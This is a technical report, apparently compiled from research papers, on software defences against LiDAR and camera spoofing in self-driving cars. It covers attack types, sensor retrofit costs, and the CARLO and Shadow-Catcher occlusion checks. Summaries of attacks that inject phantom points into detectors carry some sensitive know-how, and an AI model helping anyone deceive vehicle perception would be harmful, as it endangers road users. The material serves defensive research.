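# Software-only defences for self-driving perception when the sensors cannot be changed

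## How a self-driving car senses the road, and what software alone can change

A self-driving car steers and brakes using a model of its surroundings, which its computers rebuild from sensor data many times a second. Cameras supply images. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and LiDAR measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return. Software finds the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in this data, estimates where they are heading and plans a path around them. Someone who feeds false signals to the sensors may therefore be able to make the car brake, or fail to brake, without touching it.

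A software-only defence changes the code or models that process data from these sensors and leaves the sensors as they are. It is the option available to carmakers and fleet operators whose vehicles are already on the road and whose hardware nobody plans to replace. How much it can achieve depends on what information the software receives.

### From laser pulse to brake

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and waits for light to come back. The delay gives the distance:

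distance = speed of light × delay / 2

The calculation divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse puts the object 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. Cars mostly use this direct timing because the sensors and their signal processing are simple, according to *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020). The receiver accepts echoes only during a short window after each pulse. On the Velodyne VLP-16, the sensor in several early attack experiments, the window lasts about 667 nanoseconds, which corresponds to a range of 100 metres.

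The receiver measures a waveform in that window, the intensity of the incoming light over time. Firmware, the software built into the sensor, searches the waveform for peaks. *End-to-End LiDAR optimization for 3D point cloud registration* (2026) uses a model in which a peak counts only if it rises above a noise threshold. The firmware converts the peak's delay into a distance, combines it with the laser's direction and outputs one 3D point with an intensity value. The thousands of points from one scan form a point cloud.

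A point cloud is therefore already processed data. *PixSet* (2021), a driving dataset that includes waveforms, explains that the processing keeps the position and height of each peak and discards the rest of the waveform's shape. Sensors that report several returns per pulse keep only the few strongest peaks. *Towards Real-Time Full-Waveform LiDAR Transformers via Intensity-Guided Token Reduction and Physics-Aware Augmentation* (2026) points out that this rule can discard a real object when stronger stray reflections lie along the same ray.

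Cameras capture fine detail and colour but don't measure distance, so software has to infer depth. Radar measures range, speed and angle and works well in fog and rain, but at a lower resolution than cameras or lidar. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a type of survey called a "systematisation of knowledge", describes two ways of combining data from these sensors. Early fusion merges raw or nearly raw data before a model detects objects, while late fusion runs a separate model on each sensor's data and then matches up the boxes the models draw around objects.

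Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced the remaining steps in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system:

1. A filter uses a detailed map to drop points that lie off the road. The software sorts the remaining points, out to 60 metres by default, into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computes eight numbers for each cell, such as the number of points and their greatest height.
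2. A neural network estimates for each cell the probability that it belongs to an obstacle, along with a confidence score, a height and a class such as vehicle or pedestrian.
3. Further code keeps the cells with a probability above 0.5, groups them into clusters, discards clusters with low average confidence and draws a box around each of the rest.
4. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next and works out speed, acceleration and turning rate.
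5. A prediction module extends each track into the future, and the planner decides whether to stop, yield or change lane. Control units then turn the decision into steering and braking.

From here on, "the detector" means the model that turns sensor data into labelled boxes around objects (steps 2 and 3 in Apollo). Perception usually runs at 10 to 20 frames a second, so all the processing for a frame, including any added defence, has to fit within 50 to 100 milliseconds.

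### Why a LiDAR records a stranger's pulse

The timing formula does not identify the source of the light. A basic LiDAR records a point whenever light of the right wavelength arrives within the receive window and is strong enough to pass the threshold. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) states that any light in that window is indistinguishable from a legitimate echo. Spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false signals so that it reports something that is not there, exploits this. A false pulse produces a point at whatever distance its arrival time implies. A flood of strong pulses can also mask the genuine echo, so that the real point disappears.

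Newer LiDARs are harder to attack. Some fire at random intervals, and some send pairs of pulses with a changing gap and accept only echoes with the same gap, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. Manufacturers introduced these features mainly to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, and the features only partly protect against deliberate attacks. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) cites attack success rates above 35% against industry-grade detectors despite random timing, and Nonaka's group notes that other researchers have since defeated fingerprints based on timing alone.

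### What goes wrong, with and without an attacker

Defenders can most usefully sort attacks by how they affect the data, because that determines what evidence is left for software to find.

A phantom is an object that the vehicle perceives but that isn't there. The usual danger is needless braking. Cao and colleagues fed phantoms into Apollo's simulator, using recorded driving data. The phantoms triggered an emergency stop and kept a car from moving at a traffic light. About 60 false points were enough to make the detector report a vehicle just ahead, whereas a real vehicle there would return around 2,000.

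Removal attacks make a sensor lose the returns from a real object. The detector then has nothing to put a box around, the planner treats the space as free, and the car may drive into the object. These attacks are harder for software to handle than phantom objects, because a phantom leaves suspect points to examine.

In other attacks, the object stays in the data, but the car gets its class, position or distance wrong. Stickers on a traffic sign can cause a camera-based detector to report a different sign or none. Such errors are likely to make the car break a traffic rule, although a misplaced bounding box around a moving car can also cause tracking errors.

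Finally, blinding is a crude attack that deprives the car of usable data from part or all of a sensor's view. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that blinding a LiDAR usually causes an abrupt change in point density and ends when the interference stops. Software can therefore detect blinding much more easily than it can keep driving without the missing data.

Many of these effects occur without an attacker. Low sun or thick fog can blind a camera, and darkness degrades its images. LiDAR handles difficult light better, but weather still affects it. *Fog-FWL* (2026) describes how fog scatters laser light back to create false points and weakens the echoes of real objects until they disappear. Even in clear weather, *Ghost-FWL* (2026) has to distinguish between returns from solid objects, returns from glass and "ghosts", which are false points created by stray reflections. A defence tuned on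 clean data may mistake all of these effects for attacks. Whether fog or a laser hid a pedestrian makes little difference to the immediate braking decision, but it strongly affects how often the defence raises false alarms.

Corrupted data does not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre either. In their own *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) followed sensor errors through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning, and stressed that an attack can succeed against one component without harming the whole vehicle. The tracking module may never start a track for a phantom object that appears in only one frame. Later modules can also make an error worse. In one of the survey's cases, an attacker produces a moving phantom at medium range, which is easier than producing one directly in front of the car. The prediction module then extends the phantom's path and forecasts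 an imminent collision, so the car brakes hard.

### The software-only assumption

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that defenders "can only strengthen the software-level design, but cannot modify the AV hardware", citing cost. That restriction defines the subject of this report. They also assumed a strong attacker who fully knows the detector and the rest of the perception software.

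They did, however, limit their attacker to at most 200 false points within a horizontal angle of 10 degrees, which was all their own equipment could produce. The cost argument holds up better today than this limit does. Nonaka and colleagues still name cost as the barrier to FMCW LiDAR, which compares returning light with its own outgoing beam and so resists foreign pulses to some degree. But attack equipment can now erase objects from the output of most of the newer LiDARs that researchers have tested, so a defence that performs well under the 2020 limit has been tested against a fairly weak attacker.

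Within the assumption, software can act in four places.

A filter can remove suspect points or pixels from the raw sensor data before the detector runs. One suggestion from Cao and colleagues was to filter out LiDAR points from ground reflections. Such a filter works with any detector, but it can delete the few points that represent a distant pedestrian.

Engineers can retrain the detector's model or change its design so that it uses physical facts it previously ignored. This requires access to the model, training data and new validation, and it may make the detector less accurate on ordinary roads.

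Added code can test each box the detector outputs before the rest of the system acts on it. CARLO, a method from Sun and colleagues, checks whether solid objects could have produced the points in and around the box. Each frame has few boxes, so this takes little computation. But it can't catch an attack that makes the detector miss an object, because there is no box to test.

In the planner and the modules that feed it, software can require an object to persist over several frames, slow the car when its sensors disagree, or switch to a backup. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) proposes a backup system in which an alarm transfers control from a primary module to a verified fallback. These measures limit the damage from acting on bad data, but they don't restore lost data.

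Software can compare one sensor with another at any of these points, using raw data, the detector's internal features or finished boxes. The scheme fits less well when a single neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, because there may be no list of boxes to inspect. Zhang's survey excludes these end-to-end systems, and most of the evidence on defences comes from cars with separate modules.

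### Firmware and raw signals

Although firmware is software, a firmware update does not count as a software-only defence here, because in practice the sensor's supplier controls it. *Ghosts in the Point Clouds* (2026) notes that the signal processing in commercial LiDARs is typically proprietary. A fleet operator can neither read that code nor install a modified version.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defence can depend on whether software has access to the LiDAR's full waveforms or only to the point cloud. In a jamming attack, rapid laser pulses turn the point cloud into near-random noise. Filters applied to the points recovered no objects, but the waveforms still contained the weaker genuine echoes. The attacker's pulses look the same to all the receivers listening at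 one moment, while real echoes vary with what each beam hits, so a neural network can learn to separate the two. In physical tests, the network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% while driving.

The recovery method is entirely software, but it needs full waveforms, which ordinary LiDAR units discard to save storage, bandwidth and time. The team therefore used a LiDAR that they had developed with a major supplier to output full waveforms. A scan with 32 channels, 1,800 horizontal steps and 800 time samples per waveform contains about 46 million values, compared with 57,600 points at one point per direction. Even if a supplier released the waveforms, the wiring and computers in an existing car might not be able to handle that much data.

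A defence can reasonably be called software-only if the vehicle's owner could install it on the car's existing sensors without new parts or the supplier's help. Waveform recovery does not meet this test today, but it would if suppliers gave access to the data and the car could process it. The stronger fingerprinting that Nonaka and colleagues propose cannot meet it, because varying the strength of each outgoing pulse requires a new laser driver and receiver chip.

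### The basic measures

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. If an attacker tries to create a phantom vehicle in 200 scans and the detector reports one at the chosen spot in 160 of them, the rate is 80%. If a defence removes 150 of those phantoms, the rate drops to 10 / 200, or 5%. Sun and colleagues counted a success whenever the detector reported the false vehicle with enough confidence. Their figures therefore measure the attack's effect on the detector, while other studies use the same term for the share of trials that end in a collision or emergency stop.

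A defence must also leave normal driving intact, so the detector's accuracy has to be measured on ordinary data. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. On KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, a car counts as found only if the reported and true 3D boxes overlap by more than 70%. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together.

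Suppose a scene contains four real cars and the detector reports five boxes, in order of falling confidence:

| Box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| 2 | Yes | 2/2 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 3 | No | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| 4 | Yes | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| 5 | No | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |

Accepting all five boxes gives a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. A stricter confidence threshold that keeps only the first two boxes raises precision to 100% but leaves two cars undetected. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one score. In its simplest form, it takes the precision at each correct box, counts zero for every car the detector never finds, and averages over the real cars: (100 + 100 + 75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the calculation.

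High average precision does not show that a detector is secure. When Sun and colleagues attacked two detectors at successive stages of training, the attack success rate rose along with average precision.

Defences that raise alarms also need to be measured by their false alarm rate, which is how often they flag genuine data. A low rate per scan can still mean many false alarms per hour. At 10 scans a second, one false alarm per 1,000 scans comes to 36 an hour.

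## What it costs to change the sensors

Sun and colleagues gave cost as the reason for not changing the hardware, and few people would have disagreed in 2020. Hesai, the Chinese market leader in car LiDARs, sold its sensors that year for an average of 82,000 yuan (about $12,000), according to 金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元 中国厂商垄断全球95%市场* (2026), a summary of research by the market analysts Sigmaintell. In the second quarter of 2026 the average was 1,297 yuan (about $191). At that price, the sensor can easily cost less than the work of fitting it to a finished car. Whether a car's sensors can be changed now depends mostly on whether the car has already been built.

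### What a LiDAR costs now

Hesai doesn't publish a price per sensor, but its accounts allow a check on the 1,297 yuan. Hesai (2026) reported product revenue of 859.7 million yuan for the quarter and shipments of 628,275 LiDARs. About 44.9 million yuan of that revenue came from newer lines of business, mainly motorised joints for robots, according to Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The rest, divided by the number of sensors, gives the reported price:

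(859.7 million − 44.9 million) / 628,275 ≈ 1,297 yuan

For the half-year as a whole, the same filing lists $219.8 million of LiDAR product revenue on 1,099,998 sensors, almost exactly $200 each.

This average includes 142,371 sensors sold to robot makers, and the accounts don't separate that revenue from sales to carmakers. Car sensors may well cost more than the average, but not by much. Even if the robot makers had paid nothing, the 485,904 car sensors would have sold for an average of 1,677 yuan ($247). *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年* (董, 2026), an article from the Chinese motoring press, reports that Hesai's average price fell by about 35% in a year. Robot sensors rose from 14% to 23% of shipments over that year, which may explain some of the fall.

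The drop in LiDAR prices over a decade is far larger, though its size depends on the starting point. Sigmaintell starts from about $80,000 in 2016. Hu Yaojun, who runs Hesai's business in Japan, spoke to 中尾 in *ロボタクシー市場シェアトップだから語れるLiDAR最新動向* and started from about $30,000 in 2017. Part of the drop reflects a change of product. Sigmaintell notes that bulky spinning LiDARs are now used mainly on robotaxis and test vehicles, while production cars use smaller designs with more of the electronics on a few chips.

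The fall in LiDAR prices may also have paused. According to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, Hesai's LiDAR revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 978 million yuan on about 729,700 sensors. That is roughly 1,340 yuan per sensor, slightly more than in the previous quarter. Sigmaintell expects prices to stay stable for the next two to three years, so a carmaker would gain little by waiting for cheaper sensors.

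Cheap LiDAR has already reached cheap cars in China. Hu estimates that about 2.58 million of the 12.5 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars sold there in 2025 had at least one LiDAR. RoboSense, a rival of Hesai, expects carmakers to fit LiDAR this year to models costing as little as 60,000 yuan (about $8,800), according to ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. At Hesai's average price, the sensor would be about 2% of such a car's price. Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million LiDARs were installed in Chinese passenger cars in the first four months of 2026.

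The $200 price is what a carmaker pays on a large order from a Chinese supplier. ITC.ua gives a range of $1,000 to $75,000 for American units. Some American buyers may hesitate to buy from Hesai because the US Defense Department lists it among companies it links to China's military, a listing Hesai is fighting in court. A car may also need more than one sensor. Hesai (2025) expects three to six LiDARs, worth roughly $500 to $1,000 in total, on each Level 3 car, which drives itself in some conditions without the driver watching the road. The $200 price is also for an ordinary LiDAR, which may not have built-in protection against spoofing.

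Suppliers may not be able to sustain these prices. RoboSense sold 719,200 sensors in the first half of 2026 and lost 160 million yuan. Zhang Ruifeng, who heads the secretariat of an industry alliance in Guangdong, told Dong's newspaper that suppliers under price pressure tend to cut quality control and testing first. Some of what a carmaker saves on sensors may therefore go to repairs later.

### New designs, cars in production and cars already sold

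The designers of a new vehicle can choose the sensor, leave room for it, plan the cabling and size the computer to match. The manufacturer would have paid for most of this work anyway, so the extra cost of a better sensor is close to the difference in purchase price plus the cost of adapting the software. At $200 a sensor, cost is a weak reason to leave LiDAR out of a new model, though it may still be a good reason to avoid a much more expensive type.

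Once a model is in production, the maker can change the hardware only in cars it has yet to build. Volvo did this quickly when it dropped the LiDAR from its electric EX90 and ES90. According to Interia's *Klienci Volvo dostaną odszkodowanie. Znika ważny element wyposażenia*, Volvo ended its contract with its American supplier, Luminar, on 14 November 2025, and by the end of the year cars were leaving the factory without the sensor. The change was easy because no driving function had ever used the LiDAR, and Volvo had only collected its data for future development.

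Adding a LiDAR to a car takes more than the sensor itself. ITC.ua describes test photographs of an updated BYD Seagull, a small car that starts at 56,800 yuan, with a LiDAR on its roof. The sensor is part of a driver-assistance package with its own Nvidia computer, and BYD charges 9,900 yuan for the package on its mass-market models. That is more than seven times Hesai's average sensor price. The package price includes software and BYD's margin, so we can't work out the hardware cost from it, but it gives an idea of how much else comes with a LiDAR.

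Every hardware change also leaves the maker with two versions of the same model on the road. Software that relies on the new sensor won't work on the older cars, so the maker has to either maintain two versions of the software or write one for the older sensors.

Lautier, in *Volvo éteint définitivement le lidar de ses EX90*, reports that Volvo plans neither to remove the LiDAR from cars it has already sold nor to modify them, so the disabled sensor stays in its bump on the roof. Owners in the Netherlands get €1,500, those in Norway 18,000 kroner, and those in the United States a choice of services worth about $1,500. Volvo says the compensation reflects the value of the sensor in the car's price. The company is giving owners several times the price of a Hesai sensor while leaving the hardware unchanged, though these amounts don't show what a replacement would cost. Luminar has since gone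 bankrupt, so owners can't count on it for new units or firmware.

### What a retrofit adds to the price of the sensor

Fitting a new kind of sensor to a finished car involves a good deal of work that a factory would otherwise have done in advance:

- A LiDAR needs a rigid mount with a clear view, either on the body or behind glass that lets its laser light through. The mount must keep out water and survive years of vibration.
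- It needs power and a data cable to the driving computer, often behind interior trim.
- A technician has to calibrate it, which means measuring exactly where it sits and which way it points relative to the other sensors. If the software's idea of its direction is off by one degree, an object 60 metres away appears about a metre to one side, enough to put a car partly in the wrong lane.
- The computer needs a free input and enough spare capacity to process the point cloud. Otherwise it needs replacing too.
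- The detector has to learn the new sensor's pattern of points. Engineers must collect and label driving data from that sensor in its new position, then retrain and test the model.
- Depending on the country and on what changes, an authority may have to approve the modified car.
- Finally, somebody has to bring the car in, and a workshop has to find time for it.

A maker pays for the data, retraining and approval largely once and can spread that cost over the whole fleet, but it pays for the mount, cables and labour on every car.

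In August 2026 Geely recalled 92,915 cars in China to replace faulty LiDARs at no charge, according to *Маск был прав?* (2026). A defective chip inside the sensor could prevent the driver-assistance system from recognising some objects or giving warnings. Mechanics have to remove part of the headliner, the fabric panel under the roof, to reach the sensor, according to KP.RU's *У Geely гигантская отзывная кампания*. Some owners feared the work would cause rattles or leaks. Others complained that dealers had first blamed a dirty windscreen and found the fault only on a later visit.

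Geely hasn't published a cost per car. At $200 a sensor, the new units alone would cost about $18.6 million. Yet this is about the easiest kind of sensor replacement, because the new LiDAR fits an existing mount, plugs into an existing cable and feeds software already trained on its data. Adding LiDAR to a car that never had one would take all the steps in the list.

Repair bills can run much higher. Carscoops' *Failing Front Camera Cost One Honda Owner Nearly $3,000, Lawsuit Says* (2026) describes a single, contested case, and a maker running a planned campaign would not pay the same price per car as an owner pays for a repair. Still, the case suggests that the price of a camera is a poor guide to the price of a repair.

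### The bill for 3.2 million cars

Suppose a maker of camera-only cars, such as Tesla, wanted to add one LiDAR to 3.2 million vehicles already on the road. At $200 each the sensors would cost $640 million. The full bill is

total = number of cars × (sensor price + installation cost per car) + one-off costs

"Installation" here covers the per-car cost of the mount, cables, calibration, labour and any new computer. The table leaves out one-off costs and varies only the installation cost. In the last row, the total per car is $3,000, about the amount in the Honda lawsuit.

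| Installation cost per car | Sensors | Installation | Total | Installation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $640 million | $160 million | $800 million | 20% |
| $200 | $640 million | $640 million | $1.28 billion | 50% |
| $500 | $640 million | $1.6 billion | $2.24 billion | 71% |
| $1,000 | $640 million | $3.2 billion | $3.84 billion | 83% |
| $2,800 | $640 million | $8.96 billion | $9.6 billion | 93% |

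Installing a $200 sensor can cost more than the sensor itself. Two hours of labour at $100 an hour would match its price, before adding the cost of brackets and cables. If installation costs $1,000, getting the sensor for free would cut the total by only 17%. A further fall in LiDAR prices would therefore do little to reduce the cost of retrofitting cars already on the road.

The sensor bill would rise to $3.2 billion with either a $1,000 American sensor or a set of LiDARs at the top of Hesai's price range for a Level 3 car. The set would also cost more to install, because it has several sensors to mount and calibrate.

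Changing the sensors would also take 6.4 million hours of work, at two hours for each of 3.2 million cars. That is a year's work for 4,000 mechanics who each put in 1,600 hours. Some owners would never bring their cars in, so the maker would have to keep supporting the original hardware even after paying for the campaign.

### What the software costs

A software-only defence needs no new mounts or cables and, if the car can receive updates over the air, no workshop visit. It still costs money, but most of the cost stays the same whether the maker protects ten thousand cars or three million.

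Engineers have to build the defence and fit it to each combination of sensors and detector in the fleet. They then have to show that it stops the intended attacks without impairing ordinary driving, which takes recorded data, simulation and time on test tracks. They must also maintain it for as long as the cars are in use, perhaps 10 or 15 years. A new version of the detector can disrupt a defence tuned to the old one, and new attacks can get past it, so the team has to repeat much of the testing. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, carmakers must also have a system for managing software updates and check whether each update affects a car's approval.

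Carmakers rarely publish figures for work of this kind, so the ones here are assumptions. Thirty engineers at $250,000 a year for two years cost $15 million. The first round of validation adds $25 million, and ten years of maintenance at $6 million a year brings the total to $100 million. Spread over 3.2 million cars, that is about $31 each. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would be about $313 a car, still less than the $400 needed for a $200 sensor and $200 of installation.

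A small fleet faces a very different sum. For an operator with 2,000 robotaxis, the same $100 million programme would cost $50,000 per vehicle. Replacing a sensor at $1,200 a car, installation included, would cost $2.4 million plus the one-off work of adapting the software to it. More generally, software is the cheaper choice once the fleet is larger than

(one-off cost of software − one-off cost of retrofit) / retrofit cost per car

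If the retrofit costs $60 million in one-off spending plus $1,200 per car, the threshold is about 33,000 cars. If its one-off costs match those of the software defence, software is cheaper for a fleet of any size. One-off costs could easily be that high for a new type of sensor, which needs new training data and a full round of validation. A small operator can also buy a defence from a supplier that spreads the development cost over many customers, though the operator would still have to test the defence on its own vehicles.

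The comparison covers only financial cost. A second ordinary LiDAR may provide evidence that no software could extract from the existing sensors, but an attacker can target it too, so it may need its own defensive software.

Computing power is harder to price. The chip in a sold car has a fixed capacity, and whatever the defence uses is no longer available for a better detector or a new feature. If the chip has spare capacity, the defence displaces little today. If it is nearly full, engineers must simplify the defence, shrink the detector or drop another function to meet the processing deadline. Replacing the computer would solve the problem, but it would require a workshop visit, and the defence would no longer be software-only. Older cars that can't receive over-the-air updates need a workshop visit even for new code, so software loses some of its price advantage for them.

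### Which cars are stuck with their sensors

The cost assumption holds best for privately owned cars already on the road, especially if there are many of them and they never had the sensor in question. Their owners paid for a finished product, the maker would have to persuade each of them to bring the car in, and installation would probably cost more than the sensor. Makers can still end up replacing sensors when a defect forces them to act and a working unit fits where the faulty one was, as in Geely's recall. Replacing a sensor that is vulnerable to spoofing does not solve the problem if the new one has the same weakness.

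For car models in production, the hardware is fixed only until the next change on the assembly line, and for models still in design it isn't fixed. The price of a basic LiDAR is not enough reason to leave it out of a new car in 2026. Cost may still be a good reason if the carmaker wants a more expensive type of sensor, can't use Chinese suppliers or would need a bigger computer.

Robotaxis fall in between. They are on the road, but their operator owns them, can call them in to a depot and may have only a few thousand. The operator can replace their sensors if it is willing to take vehicles out of service and repeat the validation. Even then, the cars waiting for new hardware have to drive with the old sensors. Geely's customers were reporting LiDAR faults in June 2026, about two months before the recall.

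## Checking detected objects against LiDAR geometry

One of the simplest defences to install is a check on the detector's bounding boxes, such as CARLO. It relies on a physical invariant, a relation that genuine sensor data must satisfy because of how light and solid objects behave. The relation here is occlusion, which means that a laser pulse that hits a car doesn't go on to hit the road behind it. A detector could in principle learn this from its training data, but Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that three leading detectors had not.

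### Why 60 points could pass for a car

Cao's phantoms contained about 60 false points and spanned 8 degrees, whereas a real car would return about 2,000 points and span about 15 degrees. Real cars do sometimes return very few points, either because another object hides most of the car or because it is so far away that the laser beams have spread apart. A detector should still report a car in both cases. The gap in point counts led Sun's group to suspect that detectors had learned to accept cars with few points anywhere, including places where a real car would have to return many.

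They tested this with two experiments on KITTI scans. In one, they took 100 cars partly hidden behind other objects and moved each car's points to 5 to 8 metres in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. In the other, they did the same with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. They ran the altered scans through Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN. Apollo uses a view of the point cloud from above, PointPillars divides the space into vertical columns, and PointRCNN works on individual points.

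All three detectors reported every moved car. Their confidence changed by less than 10% for 99.5% of the partly hidden cars, and by less than 7.5% for 99.5% of the distant ones. In one example, 38 points from a partly hidden car were enough for all three to report a car 6 metres ahead.

Sun's group traced the problem to two behaviours that detectors learn because they help on ordinary roads. First, detectors learn to draw a full box around a car even when only part of it is visible. To judge whether the missing part makes sense, the network would have to relate the visible points to those on whatever blocks the rest. These points can be metres apart, but the network's convolutional layers respond mainly to patterns within a small neighbourhood. Second, detectors learn to recognise a car equally well wherever it is. For instance, PointRCNN measures positions from the centre of each candidate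 box, and the features that Apollo computes leave out location. A distant car's points therefore look just as much like a car to the detector when they appear close by.

An attacker could exploit this without knowing anything about the detector. Sun's group injected false points that imitated partly hidden cars, and with more than 60 points the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three detectors.

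### How CARLO tests a box

CARLO uses two measurements of how far the laser rays travelled. Both concern the viewing cone, which is the region covered by all the rays that head towards a box, including the space in front of the box and behind it. The quicker measurement only requires counting points:

penetration ratio = points behind the box / all points in the viewing cone

A real car stops nearly all the rays that reach it, so few points lie behind it. Rays that the attacker didn't interfere with pass through a sparse phantom and return points from the road or buildings further back.

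In a constructed example, 2,000 rays head towards a reported car and each returns one point. If the car is a phantom made of 60 false points, the other 1,940 points lie behind the box, and the ratio of these to all points is 1,940 / 2,000 = 0.97. If the car is real and 40 rays pass through its windows, the ratio is 40 / 2,000 = 0.02.

The slower measurement looks inside the box:

free-space ratio = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

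CARLO divides the space into cubic cells with 25-centimetre sides, so a box 4 metres long, 1.75 metres wide and 1.5 metres high contains 672 of them. It marks every cell as occluded, then follows each ray from the sensor to its endpoint and marks the cells along the way as free, because the light must have travelled through air to cross them. Rays stop at the near side of a real car, so most of the cells inside stay marked as occluded, but they cross much of a phantom's box.

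To set the thresholds, Sun's group calculated both ratios for real cars in KITTI's training data and for 600 simulated phantoms. The free-space ratios of the real cars and the phantoms did not overlap, even when the group allowed for small errors in the detector's boxes. With the same allowance, the penetration ratios did overlap, because points from the road surface distorted the count. But the free-space test took about 100 milliseconds per car, the entire time available for a frame at 10 frames a second, while the penetration test took about 5 milliseconds.

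CARLO therefore runs the fast test on every box and the slow test only where it needs to:

1. It calculates the penetration ratio. If the ratio is below a lower threshold, which lies just under the smallest value for any phantom, CARLO accepts the box. If the ratio is above an upper threshold, just over the largest value for any real car, CARLO rejects the box.
2. If the ratio falls between the two thresholds, CARLO calculates the free-space ratio. It compares this with a single threshold halfway between the highest value for real cars and the lowest value for phantoms.

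Together the two tests took an average of 8.5 milliseconds per car. If every box takes 5 milliseconds and the slow test adds another 100, only about 3.5% of boxes needed the slow test. This estimate is rough because the group ran the two tests on different processors. Ten cars in one scan would take about 85 milliseconds if the computer checked them one after another, so on a busy street it would still need to check several boxes at once.

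### What CARLO achieved in its first tests

Sun's group placed phantoms 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car in KITTI scans. CARLO reduced the mean attack success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. At the limit of 200 false points, the rate fell from more than 95% to less than 9.5%. The detector had misplaced the box around most of the phantoms that CARLO missed, which shifted the ratios towards those of a real car.

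CARLO also rejected some of the detectors' ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a car. As a result, the average precision of PointPillars on KITTI's moderately difficult cars rose from 76.9% to 78.6%. The score for PointRCNN hardly changed.

CARLO caught about 95% of the phantoms, and at least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were phantoms. The second figure depends on how many phantoms there are to find, so it doesn't show that false alarms are negligible. If each test scan contained one phantom, 1,000 scans would produce about 950 correct rejections and up to 5 wrong ones. The wrong rejections would continue on an ordinary drive, which has no phantoms. At 10 scans a second, there could be as many as 180 an hour, though many of them might involve the same car in successive scans.

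All the real cars that CARLO rejected were at least 40 metres away, and Sun's group concluded that rejecting them would not affect the self-driving car's immediate driving. That is a fair assumption in slow traffic, but at 108 kilometres an hour a car needs more than 40 metres to stop even under hard braking, so missing a stationary vehicle at that distance could be dangerous.

The group also tested CARLO against attackers who knew more. CARLO cut the success rate of Cao's earlier attack, which tailors its false points to Apollo, from more than 95% to less than 5%. The group then simulated an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. This attacker tried to lower the free-space ratio by making the detector draw a smaller box. This failed because the attack could only move the false points together, which hardly changed the size of the box.

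This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers only one strategy, carried out in one way. Sun's group acknowledged that better attacks might succeed and that CARLO offers no guarantee. They also expected CARLO to fail against an attacker who could inject around 1,500 points, because a phantom with that many points would look like a real car.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) tests CARLO against a stronger attacker, who belongs to a network of cars that share LiDAR data and can send altered data instead of aiming a laser. When the attacker allowed no rays to pass through the phantom, CARLO did little better than random guessing, and more than 70% of the attacks succeeded. CARLO's protection therefore depends on the attacker being unable to produce a physically plausible phantom. A roadside attacker may not be able to produce one, because a laser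 gives far less control over the points.

### Looking for the gap behind an object

Sun's group designed CARLO for cars. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt it and tested it on pedestrians, where neither ratio worked well. The penetration ratios of real and false pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space ratio was zero for most pedestrians, whether they had all their original points or only 60, because a pedestrian's box is so small that a few points fill most of it.

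Hau's group looked at the space behind the object instead. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a shadow, an area of ground that returns no points. The group examined 120 KITTI scans by hand and found a shadow behind 597 of 607 objects. For the other ten, the surroundings made the shadow impossible to identify, for example when a person stood directly in front of a vehicle.

A phantom can leave a gap too. LiDARs commonly record only the strongest return from each ray, so a false point replaces the genuine point that the ray would otherwise have produced. But the attacker has to replace nearly all the points on the ground behind the phantom to make the gap convincing. How hard that is depends on distance, as Hau's point counts for KITTI's 64-laser sensor show:

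| Distance | Average points on a car | Average points on a pedestrian | Points on a 2 m × 2 m patch of road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 859 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 288 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 196 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 103 |
| 25–30 m | 117 | 42 | 73 |
| 45–50 m | 36 | 16 | 10 |

An attacker with 200 points can match a real pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres and a real car at 20 to 25 metres. Hau's group therefore claimed that their check works reliably only up to about 10 metres, although a sensor with more lasers would extend that range.

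Shadow-Catcher begins by calculating where the gap should be. Seen from above, the two outermost lines from the sensor to the corners of the box mark its sides. Its length follows from similar triangles:

gap length = distance to the object × object height / (sensor height − object height)

If a LiDAR is 2 metres above the road and the far side of a 1.5-metre-high car is 10 metres away, the gap behind the car should be 10 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 30 metres long. Shadow-Catcher looks for points only within 20 centimetres of the ground, which excludes most branches and signs.

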